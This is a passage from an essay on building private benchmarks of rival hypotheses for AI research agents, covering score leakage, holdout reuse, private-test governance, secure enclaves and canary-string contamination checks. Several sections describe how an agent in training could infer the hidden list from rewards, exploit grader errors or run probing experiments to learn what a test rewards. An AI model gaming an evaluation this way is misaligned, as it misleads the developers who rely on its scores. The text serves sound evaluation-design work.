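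The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The complete prompts and logs would show how much direction the agents received, but finding out whether the model had learned about the system in training would require a record of the training data, which outsiders don't have.

The dispute matters for a bank because its designer may use a chatbot to draft or check the entries. In the ulcer example, a designer who pastes the list into a chat sends it to the company that runs the model. If the company trains on conversations, the list can reach a later agent without appearing in any public document. If the company says it doesn't, the designer has to rely on its word.

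### How much a score reveals

Even if the designer keeps the list out of every prompt, the scores still depend on it. The painkiller trial scores 0 bits if the ulcer bank omits painkillers and 0.40 bits if it includes them. An agent that proposes the trial and receives 0 has good reason to think painkillers aren't on the list, although a poor trial could also score 0.

A larger example shows how many scores it would take to identify a whole list. Suppose the literature contains 40 rival explanations and the designer puts 10 of them in the bank. The agent knows all 40, and knows that the bank holds 10, but not which. The number of possible lists is

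40! / (10! · 30!) = 847,660,528

or about 848 million. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 847,660,528, or about 29.7 bits of information. A yes-or-no score supplies at most one bit, so the agent needs at least 30 noiseless scores to be certain of the list.

Counting the possible results gives the same answer. A series of 29 yes-or-no scores can come out in about 537 million ways, so at least two of the 848 million lists would produce the same series, and the agent couldn't tell them apart. A series of 30 can come out in about 1.07 billion ways, enough for each list to have its own.

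Thirty scores would be enough only if the agent could choose experiments that kept splitting the lists still possible nearly in half. A simpler method is to test one rival at a time, which would take at most 39 scores if each score showed whether that rival was on the list. The agent could work out the last answer from knowing that the list has 10 entries.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of rivals an agent has to discover through repeated scoring. An agent that has read the literature can guess that the designer included the most widely discussed rivals, and a worked example or an attached review may confirm some of them.

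| Rivals the agent already knows are listed | Possible lists | Information still missing | Fewest noiseless yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 847,660,528 | 29.7 bits | 30 |
| Five | 324,632 | 18.3 bits | 19 |
| Eight | 496 | 9.0 bits | 9 |
| Nine | 31 | 5.0 bits | 5 |

These figures are lower bounds on the number of scores needed. A real agent might need far more, because its experiments will rarely concern just one rival and the scores may be noisy. If a language model grader gave the wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, each score would carry at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum would rise from 30 to roughly 56.

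The bank described here, however, returns a number, which can carry more information than a yes or no. An experiment with two possible outcomes can score anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. Rounded to two decimal places, that allows 101 different scores, so the counting argument only rules out identifying the list from four or fewer scores. Hiding the decimals would make the list harder to identify, but it would also make it harder to tell a good experiment from a slightly better one by its reward.

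An agent can also benefit from knowing only part of the list. Learning that painkillers are missing from it is enough to make the agent drop the painkiller trial. Training also provides many scores. Kriz and colleagues trained their model for 250 steps with batches of 128, which means at least 32,000 scored questions, about a thousand times the minimum of 30.

Reinforcement learning usually changes an agent's behavior without the agent collecting these scores and reasoning about them. In the method that Kriz and colleagues used, the model makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If six attempts propose antibiotic trials and score above average, while two propose painkiller trials and score below it, the model becomes more likely to propose antibiotics. It can learn to avoid painkillers without representing the fact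 that the bank omits them.

An agent can learn the designer's mistakes through the same process. If a wrong entry gives credit for measuring stomach acid, an agent in training can exploit the error without reading the entry. When it happens to measure acid in an attempt that scores higher than its others, the reward will make it measure acid more often.

An agent that sees its scores during a run might also learn to use an experiment to find out what the bank holds. Some evidence comes from the simulated diagnosis task, which has 32 diseases and 25 tests, only eight of which are informative in any one case. A further test reveals which eight but gives no information about the disease. Kriz and colleagues trained one small model with a reward for the information gained from its next test, and another with a reward that also counted the test after that. The first model started with a disease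 test. The second learned to find out which tests were informative before using them, and its test results identified the disease in 75.0% of cases after five tests, compared with 30.2% for the first.

By analogy, an agent rewarded for a whole series of experiments might propose a painkiller trial just to see whether it scored. This is a conjecture, because Kriz and colleagues trained each model only once and used no hidden bank. Such probing would also be less useful against a frozen bank than against one the designer redrew between runs, because the agent can learn what a frozen bank rewards once, during training.

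### Why protections for reused test sets don't carry over

A similar problem arises in statistics with holdout sets, data that an analyst sets aside to check a model. The first check is unbiased. But if the analyst keeps changing the model after seeing the results and checking it again, the model gradually fits the peculiarities of the holdout set, even though the analyst never trains on it directly.

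Repeated scoring inflates the best result most when the set of rivals is small. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent, counting how many of ten listed rivals each version's experiments rule out. If every version has an even chance of ruling out any given rival, all 20 are equally good and their true rate is five out of ten, but the highest count will average 7.9. With 1,000 rivals, the best version would rule out only about 53% on average, so luck would inflate its score by about 3 percentage points rather than 29.

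Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way to reuse a holdout set safely. The analyst never sees the holdout data. Instead, a program takes each measurement the analyst requests on both the training data and the holdout set. If the two results roughly agree, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single data point can influence the answers, so the analyst can't gradually reconstruct the data. The method can answer a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number of them reveal a disagreement.

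Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, addressed competitions in which entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. Their method announces a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. An entrant can't then make many tiny changes and keep the ones that happen to help. For k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score is, apart from a constant factor, at most about

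(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 100 submissions and 10,000 items, this is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only ten items, it is about 0.88, which guarantees almost nothing.

The method of Dwork and colleagues has the same difficulty with a list of ten. One entry in 10,000 changes an average score by at most 0.0001, which a little noise can hide, but one entry in ten can change it by 0.1. Noise large enough to hide that would also hide most real differences between experiments.

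Both methods also withhold information that reinforcement learning needs. Under Blum and Hardt's rule, most attempts would receive the same earlier score. If all eight attempts in a group receive the same reward, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

The guarantees also assume that the test items are a random sample from a larger population, and that the aim is to estimate performance on that population. But a designer chooses ten rivals because they are strong or well documented, not at random. The list can also leak while the score stays accurate, since an agent could learn that painkillers never earn credit while its average score remained a fair estimate of its performance on the listed rivals.

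These methods would be more useful for a bank that covers 1,000 scientific questions, each with its own short list of rival hypotheses. A developer could treat the questions as the sample and protect the average score across them. That would help when choosing between finished agents, but not during training if the agent still received a separate reward for each question.

### Training against a fixed set of animals

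The closest experimental evidence on what a model learns from a fixed list comes from the Twenty Questions study that Kriz and colleagues published in October 2026. In one experiment, they trained one version of the model to identify targets from a set of 100 mammals and another to identify targets from a set of 100 animals of many kinds. The prompt told both versions to guess an animal, so it didn't reveal that every target in the first set was a mammal. The researchers then tested both versions on animals that were in neither set.

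The model trained on mammals did worse on other animals than the same model before training. On a test with animals of all kinds, it solved 16.7% of its games, compared with 41.3% for the model trained on the mixed set, and it gained about 0.35 bits per question instead of 0.48. It also did worse on plants, celebrities and countries.

The model had learned something about the list from the reward that was not in the prompt, but it gained no advantage from it. The model trained on mammals did worse on new mammals than the model trained on mixed animals, even though a player that knows every target is a mammal can skip the question "Is it a mammal?" Kriz and colleagues suggest that a broader set exposes the model to more varied features, which help even among mammals. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow list can damage the skill the reward is meant to teach, but not that an agent can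 use repeated scores to cheat.

The experiment also can't show how much of the damage came from the scoring, because Kriz and colleagues restricted both the set used to compute the reward and the targets in the training games. The model could have picked up bad habits from playing only games whose answer was a mammal, even if the reward had been computed over all animals.

Their main experiment was more encouraging. After training against a fixed set of 200 animals, the model solved more games than the untrained model on animals, plants, celebrities and countries. The test animals came from the same 200 that determined the reward, so the improvement on animals could partly reflect familiarity with the list. That familiarity can't explain the improvement on the other three categories, because the list contained only animals.

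A larger set helped some kinds of transfer more than others. Going from 100 mixed animals to 200 raised the share of games solved only from 41.3% to 43.3% for animals, but from 28.0% to 40.7% for plants. Each model played 50 games in each of three rounds, so the difference on animals is about three games out of 150. The difference on plants is about 19 games and is much less likely to be chance, although a second training run might give a different result.

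Kriz and colleagues also tested whether training on fixed lists could improve medical questioning. They trained a separate model on three sets of 50 diseases, from dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology, and tested it on MediQ, in which a model receives partial information about a patient and asks questions to learn more. The model asked five questions, one copy of GPT-5 answered as the patient, and another copy chose the diagnosis from the conversation.

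| Test cases | Number of cases | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, with diagnoses not in the training sets | 95 | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Other specialties, such as psychiatry and cardiology | 92 | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The gains amount to about four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five in the other specialties. With so few cases, chance could explain either gain. The average probability that GPT-5 assigned to the correct diagnosis also rose, from 76.0% to 79.2% in dermatology and from 72.8% to 78.1% elsewhere, which makes a real improvement more plausible. The training was not entirely separate from the test, because the researchers took the training diseases from MediQ's answer options, though they excluded the correct dermatology diagnoses.

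A list of ten rivals is much shorter than any of these sets, and a designer who draws all ten from one school of thought may create the same problem as the list of mammals. The designer could check by training one agent on an ulcer bank without painkillers and another on a bank that includes them, then testing both on cases where a different drug causes the ulcers. If the first agent tested for drugs less often than it did before training, it would have learned from the reward to ignore a kind of explanation that the designer had only left out of the bank.

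## Keeping the bank private

A private bank is withheld by its designer from the public, the agent and the agent's developers. This protects nearly everything that matters when the questions are newly invented, but much less when the bank is drawn from scientific papers, because the papers remain public.

### What secrecy can and can't hide

Secrecy can hide whatever exists only in the designer's file. In the ulcer bank, that means the selection of rivals, the wording of each entry, the probabilities attached to the predictions, and the weights, which are the prior probabilities in the formula for expected information gain. The examples so far have given every rival the same weight. If the designer instead gave infection a weight of 0.6 and acid and stress 0.2 each, the antibiotic trial would score 0.39 bits and the stress trial only 0.25. An agent that knew the weights would propose the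 antibiotic trial, but one that assumed equal weights would have no reason to prefer either trial.

Keeping the bank private can't hide the rival hypotheses themselves, the experiments scientists have already reported, or the verdict. Because of this derivative contamination, Angulo and colleagues call a private test built on public evidence "contaminated upon creation". They consider the problem endemic in fields such as clinical genomics, law and cybersecurity, where someone must document the truth publicly before an examiner can use it as an answer. The ulcer bank has this problem, because a designer could not have stored infection as the verdict until researchers had published their trials.

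This argument is hard to answer as it applies to verdicts, but it doesn't apply to the selection, because no paper reveals which published explanations a designer chose.

### Why hiding the selection still helps

Suppose again that the literature contains 40 rival explanations and the bank holds 10 of them. An agent that has seen the bank can prepare for those 10 and ignore the rest, while one that hasn't must prepare for all 40 to be sure of covering it. If the agent prepares for only 30, and the designer drew the bank at random, it has a 3.5% chance of having covered all 10. It will cover 7.5 of them on average, though, so each rival it neglects lowers its score only slightly on average.

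Keeping the bank private is useful because it pushes an agent to prepare for every published rival hypothesis, which is close to what Chamberlin asked of scientists. An agent that responds by learning the whole literature becomes a better researcher.

Keeping the bank private adds almost nothing if it holds the 10 most widely discussed explanations, because an agent can guess them. A random draw from a larger pool of strong rivals is much harder to guess, though an agent in training may still infer the list from its rewards. Hiding the selection also does nothing to protect a score that rewards naming the right cause.

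A random draw also disadvantages honest agents, because their good tests of the other 30 rivals get no credit. A designer would need to average scores over many questions, or several draws, to learn much about an agent.

### Rivals that nobody has published

A designer can also look for rivals that have never been in print. There are three main places to find them.

| Source of rivals | Main cost | Still derived from the literature? |
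|---|---|---|
| Experts' unpublished alternatives | Specialists' time, both to write the rivals and to check them | Partly, since the experts learned the field from the same papers |
| Embargoed or unsubmitted results | Laboratories must trust the designer, and the secret ends with publication | The rivals usually are, but the decisive result is not |
| Simulated worlds with invented laws | Building the simulator, with no guarantee that skill there carries over to real science | No, unless the designer adapts published laws |

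Mathematicians have the most experience with unpublished expert material. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a test of several hundred original problems that typically take a specialist several hours each (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps most of the problems private. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports on First Proof, a smaller set of previously unseen problems on which the best AI model scored 6 out of 10.

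Experts' unpublished hypotheses would be harder to use than their unpublished mathematics, because a second mathematician can check the answer to a new problem. An unpublished explanation for ulcers has not been reviewed or tested, and the expert may not have published it because it seemed weak. The designer would need other specialists to judge each rival, and would lose some of the independence that came from taking rivals from published papers.

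Embargoed results are more valuable, because they supply a real verdict that no paper has reported. But an unpublished result can still be easy to guess. Penadés's team had not published its finding about phage tails when it tested Co-Scientist, yet the title of its 2023 paper gave away much of the answer. A designer would have to search a laboratory's earlier papers, preprints and conference talks for similar hints, and ask whether anyone had pasted a draft into a chatbot. Laboratories also have little reason to delay publication for a test, so each result would stay secret for months at most.

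A test made of questions that nobody has answered doesn't need a laboratory's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a test of 68 mathematical problems, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. Models work without internet access, using an offline collection of mathematics papers. A model whose training data ends before August 2026 can't have memorized the solutions, but Epoch AI expects them to enter training data eventually. The test relies on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, but no program can settle an open question about ulcers this way.

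In a simulated world, the designer invents the laws and therefore knows from the start which hypothesis is correct. The simulator can also supply exact probabilities for each prediction, whereas a bank drawn from papers can provide only estimates. Designers often save work by altering published laws, as Zhao and colleagues did in SciGame, but an agent can then recall the unaltered part. Inventing the laws entirely prevents this. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan for ARC-AGI-3, a test made of hundreds of interactive environments that no system had seen before.

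The drawback is that the rivals' strength now depends entirely on the designer. Nobody has defended an invented law against critics, and a designer who invents one true law and nine implausible ones has created the weak rivals the bank was supposed to prevent.

### How private sets have fared

A private test can expose memorization of a public one if the two are equally hard. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM-8K with GSM1k, a private set of similar school mathematics problems. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, the accuracy of popular model families such as Mistral fell by up to 13% on the private set. That is the largest drop, so it doesn't show how much a typical model gained from memorization.

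The method doesn't transfer easily to a bank of rival hypotheses. Although anyone can write a new arithmetic problem that is as hard as an old one and has a different answer, a designer can't write a new explanation for ulcers that is as plausible and well supported as infection.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, uses several levels of secrecy. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 has 400 public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies that run those models. The private tasks decide the prizes in a public competition. According to the foundation's competition page, *ARC Prize 2025*,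 entries can't use the internet on the private tasks, which rules out GPT, Claude and every other model that runs only on its developer's computers. The best-protected tasks therefore can't be used to test many of the systems people most want to compare.

Chollet and colleagues found signs of ARC material in the reasoning of one of these models, Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's testing program gives a model each grid as rows of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. The model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC assigns to those numbers. They conclude that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

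The public tasks use the same colors, so this isn't evidence that the private tasks leaked. But the two sets may be so alike that training heavily on the public tasks prepares a model for the private ones. Chollet and colleagues think this is happening with both versions of the test. A bank drawn from papers faces a similar risk, because its hidden entries come from the same literature as everything the agent has read about ulcers.

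### The dispute over FrontierMath

A test kept from the public can still be open to a developer. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and OpenAI soon reported that its model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed around then that OpenAI had supported the project, but not who could see the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it.

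Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, someone replying for Epoch AI cites a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems in training, and another participant urges Epoch AI to get that in writing. A participant in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that such a promise wouldn't be enough, because a developer could keep the problems out of training and still use them to check a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution and can then help train another model. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI did this or trained on the problems.

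Epoch AI's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. This only partly protects the answers, because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. In early 2025, *Don't over update on FrontierMath results* noted that no scores on this set appeared to be public.

A developer with the same access to a bank of rival hypotheses could benefit without training on the entries, by testing many versions of its agent against the bank and keeping the one that scored best.

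### Sending a private test to a hosted model

An evaluator usually tests a commercial model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's owner receives these requests as readable text. Contracts can forbid the owner from keeping them, but they could still end up in later training data by mistake.

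The grader poses more risk to the bank's privacy than the agent does, because the grader's prompt contains the entries. If the grader is a hosted model, every grading request sends part of the bank to an AI company. The designer can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running the grader on their own machines. The agent's requests will still reveal the questions.

The bank can also leak through a search tool. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* explains that the foundation turns off web search during its tests because a model's queries could carry semi-private tasks onto the web. A research agent can't easily give up search, but it could use a fixed offline collection that excludes the answers.

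Evaluators often rely on zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their requests. The foundation requires this from every provider it tests but accepts that some tasks may still leak over time. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate computer screens, is stricter about its private part, which evaluators don't run without an adequate guarantee against retention or other use.

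This rule can leave a model without a score. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required users to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days. It said that no workspace with access to the models under this policy could have zero data retention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for this reason. An evaluator can't check what happens to a stored prompt, even though storing it isn't the same as training on it. Anthropic later changed its terms. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Anthropic introduced a system with Fable 5.1 that it says gives customers the same privacy as zero retention.

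### Evaluation by a trusted third party

A third party can hold the bank and run the test, so the agent's developer never sees the entries. The third party can download an open-weight model, but owners of commercial models rarely hand over their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a test.

Their alternative is a secure enclave, a computing environment that the chip seals off from the rest of the machine. The procedure has four main steps.

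1. The enclave starts, and the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a key that even the machine's owner can't read.
2. The chip signs a hash of the enclave's software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, so both sides can check that the enclave is running what they agreed to.
3. The evaluator sends in the test and the owner sends in the model, both encrypted on the way.
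4. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Trask and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Google had not rewritten all of the model's software in open code, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The evaluators accepted this, but they had to trust the model's owner to some extent, which the design is supposed to make unnecessary. Encryption should slow the computation by less than 5%. The main burden is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

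An enclave would suit a finished research agent that works from an offline collection of papers. It would be a problem for an agent with live web search, because it keeps the test secret by blocking outgoing messages. It would also work poorly for training, because the scores it released would gradually reveal the bank.

A third party also has to be independent. Epoch AI was a separate organization from OpenAI, but its contract gave OpenAI the problems and a say over disclosure. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations from AI companies too, but it publicly names its donors, gives them no special access to private tasks, and excludes staff with an interest in a company from decisions about testing that company's models.

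### What outsiders can no longer check

A secret bank may contain weak or mistaken rivals that outsiders can't find. FrontierMath shows how many errors can survive in a private test. Experts who re-examined a random sample of its problems for Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that corrected errors in 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. Secrecy limited who could find the errors, though it may not have caused them. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

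Errors in a bank would be harder to spot than wrong answers to mathematics problems, which conflict with a proof. No proof shows that a relapse probability should be 0.8 instead of 0.6. Specialists might notice the mistake, but only if they could read the entry.

Outsiders also can't tell how many attempts a developer made before publishing a score. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that closed tests make it harder to understand why a score changed, and still let developers experiment privately and publish only their best results. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard before publishing the top scorer. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to limit this by barring developers from using its tests to refine a model and by setting a deadline for publishing results.

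Some designers publish everything except the live questions. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, releases its method, results and sample questions that don't count toward scores. *GUIGuard-Bench* ties each private run to a fixed version of the data, code, prompts and grading model, and reports public and private scores separately. The ARC Prize Foundation has three outside professors review its testing policy, but not every result. These measures help outsiders judge the procedure, but they still have to take the hidden questions on trust.

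A bank drawn from papers allows a better compromise because its rivals are already public. The designer could publish the whole pool of 40 explanations, with their sources and predictions, and keep only the random draw of 10 secret. Specialists could then challenge any weak rival or doubtful probability without learning which 10 were drawn. An agent could also study the pool, but it would have to prepare for all 40.

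The designer could also publish a hash of the secret list so that outsiders could later confirm the list hadn't changed. The designer would need to add a long random string to the list before hashing it. Otherwise, a computer could hash all 848 million possible lists and find the one that matched.

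## Canary strings and other tests of whether an agent has seen the bank

A private bank can leak through a grading request, a shared folder or a careless upload, and its designer may never find out. One easy precaution is to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the bank's file. Developers can use it to keep the file out of their training data, and testers can use it later to check whether the file was included anyway.

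### How a canary string works

Canary strings for AI tests go back to BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tasks from 2022. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong post, the BIG-bench canary is a single hexadecimal string that was meant to appear in the tasks and in any discussion of them, so that those texts could be filtered out of training data.

1. The designer generates a long random string and adds it to every file of the test.
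2. People who copy the files or write about the questions include the string.
3. Before training a model, the developer searches the collected documents for the string and deletes those that contain it.

After training, a tester turns off the model's search tool and asks it for the string. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a model will not produce the right one by luck. If the model produces it, the string was somewhere in the training data.

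Filtering works best when the string appears in every document that might give away an answer, including blog posts and forum threads, but detection works best when it appears only in the test files, because then a model that can reproduce it must have trained on those files. BIG-bench's approach favored filtering. Many later tests built their own canaries around the BIG-bench string, so that a developer who filtered only for the original would still remove their files.

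### Models that reproduce the BIG-bench string

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post by the same author, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 could reproduce the string reliably and infers that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data.

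A model can recall the BIG-bench canary string without having seen any BIG-bench questions, because it may have learned the string from a blog post about AI evaluation, a discussion of BIG-bench or the files of another test that borrowed it. The recall shows only that the developer left at least some documents with the string in the training data. Those documents may have included test files, but a tester would have to ask the model about the questions themselves to find out.

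A model's failure to reproduce the canary string is also weak evidence that it hasn't seen the bank. Someone may have copied the questions without the string, or a program that cleans up web pages may have deleted it as meaningless text. The string may also have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorize it.

The later post says Dave Orr has confirmed that Google chooses not to filter by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. It says the string's presence is harder to explain in Claude Opus 4.5's case, because Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that the company does filter by canary string.

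### Filtering by string or by content

The author considers Google's methods weaker and gives three examples of what they would let through: a benchmark that Google didn't think to exclude, a blog post that reproduces a model's reasoning on test problems and carries the canary, and a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a test question on hummingbirds.

Someone who replied to the post, and who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini but no other model, thinks Google's filter is the stronger of the two methods but would prefer to use both. Google's filter looks for the text of benchmark questions, so it should catch the model's reasoning and the hummingbird discussion whether or not they contain a canary.

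The hummingbird example counts against canaries, because ornithologists have no reason to add one to their discussion. A content filter would catch the discussion if the ornithologists quoted the question, but neither method would catch it if they only discussed the bird. The author's forgotten benchmark is a better argument for canaries, because a canary filter can remove a test the developer has never heard of, while a content filter can remove only the tests on the developer's list.

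All five models date from 2025 or earlier, but two model reports from late 2026 show how content filters work now. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for runs of eight tokens that also appear in a test. The developers scanned all their training data against 208 benchmarks, then removed the matches for the 18 on which they report results. Matches were rare, appearing in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. The report acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

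*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that compares each example from the later stages of training with every question in 30 benchmarks, using two measures of similarity, and passes the closest matches to a judge. The judge looks for direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods. The filter removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 6% of the benchmark questions. Leaked methods are the most relevant category for a bank, since a report of the antibiotic trial reveals a method. But the developers ran this filter on post-training data, and an agent would learn about most published trials in pretraining.

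Another common filter, which scores documents for quality and keeps only the best for training, can make leaks worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, tested how four such filters rank benchmark questions. One, which the developers of OLMo 2 used, ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as likely to appear in a training batch, because the question would stay while 95% of the other text was removed. The filter built for Gaperon did not noticeably favor benchmark questions, so the effect depends on how developers train the filter.

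### What a canary can do for a bank

A canary suits a private bank in one respect, because a developer needs only the string to filter by it. Filtering by content would require the bank's text, which the designer is trying to withhold.

The designer could use two strings to avoid the conflict between filtering and detection. One would be a string that developers may already filter for, such as BIG-bench's. The other would be new and placed only in the bank's file. A model that knew the second string would almost certainly have trained on the file or a copy of it. The designer could also include both strings in the grader's prompt, which contains the entries, in case the company that runs the grader later trains on stored requests.

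A canary string in the bank doesn't mark the papers behind it. The paper that proposed infection as the cause of ulcers has no canary, and neither do the reviews and textbooks that repeat its conclusion, so a canary filter will keep all of them. The designer can't add a string to copies already in circulation. A canary can therefore help with direct contamination but not with derivative contamination, and an agent that shows no knowledge of the string could still know the verdict.

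### Tests that need no canary

Researchers have also looked for signs of training in how a model predicts the test's text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in other orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should give it no higher probability than any other order, but a model that has memorized part of the file may.

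In the simplest version, the tester computes the log-probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shufflings. The p-value is

p = (number of shufflings more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shufflings scores higher than the published order, p is 0.01. Oren and colleagues developed a faster version that splits the file into sections and compares the published order of each section with the average of its shufflings. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets of roughly 1,000 questions each. The faster version clearly detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of widespread contamination when they tried it on four public models.

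The test's main attraction was a guaranteed limit on false alarms. A designer could get that guarantee for a bank by shuffling its entries before saving the file. But the test needs log-probabilities, which the companies behind leading models now rarely or never reveal. It also can't detect whether a model has seen the papers behind a bank, because those papers have no common order to memorize.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's output. The model is given the beginning of a document and asked for the next token, then asked again with extracts from similar documents placed before it. The extracts tend to help if the document is new to the model, since they show what this kind of text looks like, and to hinder if the model has memorized the document.

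The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one patent text from a small model's training data, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent too new to be in that data, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09. The prediction changes for only about a tenth of tokens, so Lau and colleagues save money by testing 16 tokens per document, chosen from passages that overlap with the extracts.

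On 11 open models whose training data is known, the method separated collections of documents the models had seen from collections they hadn't with an AUC of 0.952. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen collection scores higher than an unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Earlier methods that also relied on output alone reached 0.56 to 0.73. The unseen collections were all newer than the training data, so some of the difference could come from changes in writing over time. The method is also much weaker on single documents, with an AUC of about 0.74 in a test on seven models. A designer could use it to learn that a model has probably seen a collection of ulcer papers, but it would be a poor way to check for the one paper on grain mold.

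The method used by Lau and colleagues did not work on leading commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the correct next token only about 1% of the time. For Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, texts that the models had very probably seen scored close to texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that the extracts make little difference. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which some companies no longer allow.

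*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) studies models that write out long reasoning before they answer, as most research agents now do. One of its experiments shows how much an undetected leak could raise scores. A model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks had an average score 10.8 points higher than a model trained on 15,000 clean examples.

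These tests are most useful when run on the bank's own file, because running them on the published papers would mostly confirm that the agent had read about ulcers. The designer could write twice as many entries as the bank needs, pick half at random for the bank and keep the rest private. The unused entries would have the same style and subject matter as the others, so if the agent treated the two halves differently, the most likely reason would be that it had seen the bank.

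### Checks on tests built from papers

People who build tests from published papers have used more direct checks. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had agents reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers. Each agent received the paper with its key values masked, along with the data and a place to run code. To estimate how much the agents remembered, Ye and colleagues made them guess every answer without the code tools. The seven models guessed correctly between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time.

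Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their test, but they warn that these rates are not a strict upper limit. The rates also look less reassuring next to the models' scores with code, which were only 14% to 22%.

| Model | Score with code | Correct without code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% to 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.0% to 8.3% |
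| o4-mini | 14% | 7.1% to 8.0% |

For o3 and o4-mini, guessing did about half as well as running the analysis. Some of those guesses may have come from general knowledge of astronomy rather than memory of the paper. Memory could also help in ways this check misses, such as when an agent computes two values and submits the one it recognizes.

A designer could use the same check for the ulcer bank's verdicts by asking the agent for the cause of ulcers before it runs any experiments. The check would not work for experimental design, because an agent can propose an antibiotic trial without tools, whether or not it remembers one.

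In *AgentIdeaBench*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can propose good scientific hypotheses, either from a supplied reading list or after their own search. They asked 21 models to recite the background section and reference list of each paper the test was based on. They measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.014 for the backgrounds and 0.060 for the reference lists. The models said they didn't know the paper in 91% of cases when asked for the background and 79% when asked for the reference list.

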